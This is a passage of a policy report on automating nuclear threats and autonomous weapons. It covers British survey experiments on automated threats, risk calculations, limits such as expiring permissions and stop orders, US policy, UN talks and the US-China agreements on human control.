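Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Their proposed system now had a manual mode, in which it would only advise the president, and an automatic mode. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary, which is almost exactly Schelling's steering wheel example. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they didn't. This would help against some faults, but it would help much less if all the algorithms were trained on the same simulations, because they could then make the same mistakes.

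### Testing the threat on British politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom to test whether automation makes a threat more believable. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. All participants first read an ambiguous threat in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons.

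Participants then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed this line. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected missiles or strike aircraft. In that version, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

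In the first two experiments, members of the public each read one of the explicit threats. The second experiment was a harder test because it left out a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". In the third, Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the explicit threat under Putin's control.

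| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to give in | Estimated chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Same direction, but not statistically significant | Higher |
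| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher: about 9 points fewer supported crossing the line | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% with the ambiguous threat to 56% with an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The effect on the MPs was in the same direction but smaller.

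The MPs' answers don't fit Schelling's reasoning very well. Throwing away the steering wheel should work by convincing the other driver that you won't swerve, but the MPs became more willing to give in without becoming more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down to a machine. Both explanations are guesses, and the effect is small. Nine per cent of 117 is about ten people, and the average answer moved by 0.18 on a seven-point scale.

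The automated threat also provoked a public backlash against Russia. Compared with the ambiguous threat, it made people more likely to see Russia as dangerous, keener on military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. An explicit threat under Putin's control provoked about as much backlash, so people seem to have been reacting to nuclear blackmail in general. The MPs did not answer these questions.

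The experiments probably show automated threats at their most persuasive, because participants knew for certain that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that no state would publish the system's source code for its enemies to study, and that if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff about having them. Still, a rival may back down even if it only suspects that the system is real.

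The scenario also casts doubt on automation as a way to keep the peace, because Russia was the aggressor and the automated threat helped it keep what it had taken.

### When an automatic threat pays

A simple calculation shows how much an automated threat has to achieve. Suppose a leader loses 10 if a rival defies the threat and 1,000 if the nuclear weapons fire. Without automation, the rival defies the threat 20% of the time and the leader backs down, so the expected loss is

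0.2 × 10 = 2

With automation, the chance of defiance falls to 0.1%, but any defiance now sets off the weapons. They may also fire because of a false alarm, with probability *f*. The expected loss becomes

0.001 × 1,000 + *f* × 1,000 = 1 + 1,000*f*

Automation is worthwhile only if this is less than 2, so *f* has to be below 0.1%. That limit applies to the whole time the system is on. If the chance of a false alarm were one in 10,000 each day, the system would reach the limit in ten days.

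The example favors automation by assuming that it almost eliminates defiance. If defiance fell only to 0.2%, the expected loss would already be 2, even with no false alarms. The British experiments found changes of roughly ten percentage points, though in shares of opinion, which are not the same as a government's chance of defying a threat. If defiance fell by nine points, from 20% to 11%, the expected loss would be 110. An automatic threat has to work nearly every time to justify its risks, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it would.

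The model also leaves a lot out. It treats *f* as a known number, although nobody could measure a chance of 0.1% for a system that must never fire in a test. It counts only the leader's losses, although most of the people who would die in a nuclear war live elsewhere or have no say in the decision. It does not include the possibility that the rival builds an automatic system too, so that one false alarm sets off both. Defiance can also be accidental. A NATO pilot who strayed over Estonia could trigger the Russian system in the scenario even if every government in the alliance had decided to give in.

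The model does not account for the patience that Perimeter was supposed to allow a leader. An automatic backup could reduce the total risk if it stopped a nervous leader from launching on a false warning. The calculation would then need to include the chance of a mistaken launch by people as well as by the machine.

### Confidence in retaliation

If the gamble is usually bad, the governments most likely to take it are those that think their other options are worse. This is central to Horowitz's 2026 argument. He expects a nuclear state's willingness to automate dangerously to depend on how confident it is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

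Automation offers speed and a guarantee that someone or something will respond, but it sacrifices some reliability and control. A state whose submarines would survive any attack gains little from the speed, because it can retaliate later. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first half hour may think the trade-off worthwhile. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate than the United States. Perimeter fits this pattern, because Soviet leaders feared such an attack.

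AI can also weaken this confidence. Drones and software might track the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and networks of underwater sensors might follow submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will work well soon, because a truck can move before a missile reaches it and covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors. But a government that wrongly thinks an enemy can find its submarines has the same reason to automate as if the enemy really could.

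The type of government may matter too, though the direction is unclear. Horowitz suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers, might like a machine that can't refuse an order. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that such leaders are especially unwilling to hand big decisions to anyone or anything else. The Soviet Union, an authoritarian state, left the last step of Perimeter to officers who could have refused.

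Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, and several have pledged to keep people in control of launch decisions. Shanahan also warns that merely believing a rival has put AI into these systems could be destabilising.

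If Horowitz is right, the first of Lowther and McGiffin's alternatives, forces that can survive a surprise attack, would remove much of the need for the automated system they propose. Each side would also benefit if its rival felt secure, but armed forces spend heavily on finding enemy submarines, which makes the rival less sure that its forces would survive.

Schwartz and Horowitz say that stronger second-strike forces would reduce the incentive to automate "at least for defensive purposes". This argument is weaker for threats like the one over Estonia, because a government that was sure it could retaliate might still automate a threat to hold on to conquered territory, especially if it was losing the conventional war. For that case, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that states threaten sanctions against anyone who builds such a system, and that NATO use wargames to plan its response.

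## Technical and legal limits that leave room for human judgement

A government that rejects automatic threats still has to decide how much its ordinary weapons may do by themselves. Engineers and commanders can limit these weapons in several ways. Each limit protects against a particular failure, but most also create a weakness that an enemy can exploit.

### Limits on area, time and target

Operating limits make a system less likely to meet a situation nobody foresaw, though they don't help it understand one. Suppose one armed drone searches a square of sea 40 kilometres on each side for two hours, while another searches a 10-kilometre square for half an hour. The second drone covers a sixteenth of the area for a quarter of the time. If harmless vessels turn up evenly across the sea and through the day, it will meet one sixty-fourth as many.

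The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires, among other things, that designers build weapons to finish an engagement within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must stop or get input from its operator.

Limits on target type prevent whole categories of mistakes. A patrol boat that may fire only at vessels moving faster than 30 knots won't fire at a drifting ship, but it also won't fire at a slow boat full of explosives. Enemies can learn any of these limits and use them to avoid attack. A limit on area also fails if the system can't determine its location, which can happen when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

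### Stricter approval in a crisis

A crisis often calls for stricter approval than open war because of the harm a wrong shot could do, though it also tempts commanders to loosen the rules. A navy could link the patrol boat's permissions to the political situation, as in this invented scheme.

| Situation | What the boat may do by itself | Who can allow more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patrol | Follow, film and warn | The commander, for one vessel at a time |
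| Crisis | Follow and film from a greater distance | The admiral, for one vessel at a time |
| Open war | Fire at warships in a set area | The commander, for a new area or target type |
| Ceasefire | Return to port | The government |

The looser settings should lapse after, say, 12 hours unless someone renews them. If people then forget about the boat, it becomes too cautious instead of too aggressive.

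The main drawback is that a surprise attack would catch the fleet in a strict setting. A navy might accept this for an uncrewed boat, but it would probably let a crewed ship's guns shoot at incoming missiles in every situation. Changing the setting can also go wrong. In 2003, by Hawley's account, an order to ready Patriot launchers caused one to fire. Designers can reduce this danger by making "get ready" and "you may fire" separate commands.

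A system can also hold fire when it is uncertain, or refer the case to a person. Horowitz and Scharre's paper for CNAS describes a simpler version, a "shoot-second posture" in which autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired at them. If every navy adopted it, no machine would start a fight unless its sensors mistook something harmless for a shot. If there were 10,000 encounters a year and sensors made that mistake once in every 100,000 encounters, a machine would start a fight about once a decade. The posture lets the attacker shoot first, which matters little if the target is a cheap boat, unless that boat is protecting a ship with 200 sailors.

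### Expiry, recall and a stop order

A recall order can't reach a weapon that is out of contact. Permission that expires solves this problem, because the weapon stops unless a new message arrives. If each patrol boat needs a new permission every 30 minutes, a commander who learns of a ceasefire can stop sending them, and even a boat whose radio has failed will stop attacking within 30 minutes. As early as 1907, the Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control.

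If each permission lasts only 30 minutes, an enemy can disarm every boat by jamming the messages for that long. A 12-hour permission would resist jamming much better, but the boats might then fight on for half a day after a ceasefire. A navy could therefore use short permissions in a crisis and longer ones in war. It would also have to decide what a boat does once its permission expires, since a drifting armed boat is a hazard to everyone.

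When every boat in a fleet could have the same fault, there needs to be a way to halt the whole fleet. In the earlier example of 200 boats with a faulty software update, the fleet made 40 wrong engagements even though people stopped it within two minutes. An automatic cap could stop it sooner. If the boats had to pause after ten engagements in any ten minutes, at that rate they would reach the cap in 30 seconds. But the boats would need working radios to keep a joint count. Without them, each boat could count only its own shots, and even a cap of one shot per boat would allow 200 across the fleet. An enemy could also send ten decoys to trigger the pause just before a real attack.

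A person who can order the boats to stop can sometimes tell decoys from a fault. The stop order should run on equipment separate from the software that may have failed, and it needs strong protection against forgery, because a rival who faked it would disarm the fleet. The duty officer also needs permission to stop the boats first and justify it later. An officer who fears a court martial for disarming the fleet will wait for proof, and in this example each minute of waiting adds 20 wrong engagements.

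### Tests with unfamiliar cases

Testers could look for what a specification left out by using cases, such as a fishing boat at anchor or a burning coast guard ship, from people who did not help write the rules. Officers who know the commander's intent would then judge the results, and an opposing team would try to trick the system.

Such tests are good at finding failures but poor at proving that a system is safe. If a system fails in a share *p* of encounters, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is

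(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system has a probability *p* of failing each independent test, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 flawless tests, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the system fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000, they would need 300,000 flawless tests. A simulator can run that many, but the result applies only to situations like the simulated ones.

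Testing also takes time, and CNAS warns that armed forces may cut it short if they expect a rival to field its weapons first. It suggests, among other measures, that countries adopt common standards and publish how they test their weapons without revealing what the weapons can do. If this worked, enemy weapons would be more effective as well as less prone to accidents, so a government would have to decide whether it feared accidents more than effective enemy weapons.

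American policy favours speed, at least for defences against drones. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials should issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and should finish legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

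There is a good case for this, since a defence can't protect anyone while it is waiting for approval. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk. That saves time, but safety then depends heavily on who decides what counts as a material change. For example, an interceptor that passed its tests at a desert base might encounter hobby drones and medical helicopters at a base near a city.

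### Whether a person should approve every attack

None of these measures requires a person to approve each shot, and some officers and scholars think approval is the wrong stage at which to rely on human judgement. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, as NDTV reports, warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Hepworth and colleagues also put more of the human role before the fight. On this view, an officer with twelve seconds to approve a shot adds almost nothing, and the useful judgement comes when people design the weapon, test it and authorise its use in a particular place for a particular time.

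Others want the law to guarantee a minimum of human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, fears that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions people must make, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility and judgement in military AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, notes that Congress has not passed either.

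The drifting ship that the patrol boat meets is a difficult case for the first view, because the people who used their judgement in advance didn't think of a ship without power. More careful design would catch this case and miss some other one. Supporters could answer that narrow limits make surprises rare. That is convincing for a gun that shoots only at supersonic missiles, but much less so for a boat in a disputed fishing ground, where many of the vessels it meets will be harmless.

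A law requiring a person's approval would help the drifting ship only if that person could notice what the boat had missed. The person would need a camera image, time to look at it and the freedom to refuse, and an approval requirement alone would not guarantee any of these. The Patriot crew had the final say over the Tornado in 2003 and still fired on it. A better law would set conditions for approval, such as evidence other than the machine's label and a minimum time for review. It would also need an exception for incoming missiles, and governments would argue over how wide that exception should be.

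The argument from speed is weakest for planned strikes. Early in the war with Iran, American forces hit about 340 targets a day. Checking each one for an extra hour would have taken 340 hours a day, or the work of about 43 people on eight-hour shifts. An armed force that can strike so many targets can presumably train 43 more reviewers, even though trained reviewers are scarce. The delay would matter more for moving targets, some of which would be gone within the hour.

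A person should normally approve attacks on targets that will still be there later, while missile defence has to rely mostly on advance authorisation. The difficult cases lie in between, such as when a drone with a failing radio link briefly detects what may be a rocket launcher. Letting the launcher escape may be acceptable to avoid a mistake if it is not about to fire, but if it is, waiting could lead to the deaths of the people it is aimed at.

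### American policy and law

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, binds the American armed forces and the department's civilian staff. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A commander may satisfy this requirement by carefully choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, without anyone approving each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress.

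President Trump's June 2026 memorandum set a deadline of early September for an update. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security and called for systems that are reliable and controllable. AP adds that AI must "respect the chain of command". The patrol boat that fired on the drifting ship would pass that test, because it was following a rule that the chain of command had approved.

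Similarly, the April doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but NDTV reports that it doesn't provide them.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 directs officials to adopt AI faster and to write contracts that permit "any lawful use". It binds the department's buyers but adds no requirement for human approval, and no American law bans autonomous weapons in general. The AI company Anthropic wanted a contract that would keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons. AP reports that Hegseth insisted on all lawful uses and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic sued. Even if the company wins, its terms will cover only its own products.

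The new Autonomous Warfare Command will influence military purchasing more than the rules on when the military may fire. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The memo's milestones cover careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, among other things, but include no rules on the use of force.

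Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says more specifically that the president can create the command himself but may need a new law for its special budget and purchasing powers. A Senate bill would let a similar command run operational tests, so the organisation responsible for fielding these weapons quickly would help decide whether they were ready.

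The rule for nuclear weapons is more explicit. America's defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. The policy covers the last steps before a launch, but it allows AI in the warning systems and advice that a president would rely on. A president who acted on a false warning would still comply with it.

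### The UN talks

The UN expert group's September 2026 report does not bind any government. Its description of lethal autonomous weapons would exclude decision-support software such as Maven, where a person approves the target.

States agreed at the review conference of 16–20 November to a two-year process in which experts may recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for resisting stronger language, according to AP reporting in NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

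Many states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and by the middle of the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference works by consensus, so a few objectors can block what a large majority wants. A protocol would also bind only the states that accepted it. Until one is in force, the existing law of war applies. It forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how much of an attack a person must decide.

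The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover a language model that gives a different answer each time. Both bans might leave out the patrol boat, because its rule is entirely predictable and it aims at engines rather than people. The sailors on the drifting ship would then depend on the restrictions for protection, and states would find those the hardest part of the treaty to agree on.

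### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment with no inspections, and it doesn't cover Russia or conventional weapons. CNAS had suggested in 2021 that nuclear states make a similar agreement, partly because cheating would do little harm. Most governments would sign only if they already planned to keep people in charge, so they would give up little even if a rival cheated.

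According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi went further on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover every automatic gun on a warship, while the second might cover none of them. China's news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes. VOA adds that the agreement is not in any written statement from the talks.

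Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice. The word "major" in the agreement is a particular problem for mistakes that begin small. When a frigate fires at one aircraft, it may be unclear whether the action is major until the other side responds.

In September the two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the text defines an "incident".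 Nothing public obliges either government to use the channel.

The US and Chinese armed forces are holding separate talks on crisis communication. A working group first met in Washington on 2–3 November, and the two sides are preparing a memorandum. But China suspended the military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed to reopen it in 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Either government could close the line again in protest, so it might be unavailable when a machine fires by mistake.

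### Rules for encounters between armed forces

Some agreements try to prevent the incidents that hotlines help to manage. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment and set up regular consultations. CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, especially ships and aircraft. Under it, governments could share information about deployments in disputed areas and agree on how their machines behave when they meet.

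A ban on using targeting radar at close range, for example, would remove the trigger for the clash between the rival fleets in the strait. Each side could also check compliance more easily than with a treaty about software, because it can see whether a boat keeps its distance but can't read the other side's code. Machines might follow the rules more consistently than crews, who sometimes harass each other out of boredom or pride.

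Rules of this kind last only if breaking them brings no advantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. Submarines could not easily do this without surfacing and exposing themselves, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. An autonomous boat that always gives way would similarly tempt a rival to break the rules, because the rival could push it out of disputed waters by steering straight at it.

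The record of similar agreements is mixed. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. India and China fought on their border in 2020 despite their own agreements, but CNAS thinks these probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally avoided using firearms.

A more modest idea is to mark autonomous vessels with paint, lights or a radio signal, so that a captain who meets one knows not to expect an officer's discretion. But a navy could falsely mark a crewed boat as autonomous to frighten others away, or leave an autonomous one unmarked to hide what it is. Many systems also switch between modes, and a captain who trusted an outdated mark could be worse off than one who saw no mark at all. Accurate marking has a drawback too, because a rival would know that it could sink the boat without killing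 anyone.

Governments could instead keep autonomous weapons out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes and waters that two states claim. This would protect airliners and fishing crews without requiring the machines to recognise them. CNAS expects it to work best where the governments already acknowledge a dispute and have arrangements to keep their forces apart. Elsewhere, a government may refuse to withdraw its autonomous boats from the waters where a mistake is most likely to start a war, because it fears that doing so would weaken its claim.
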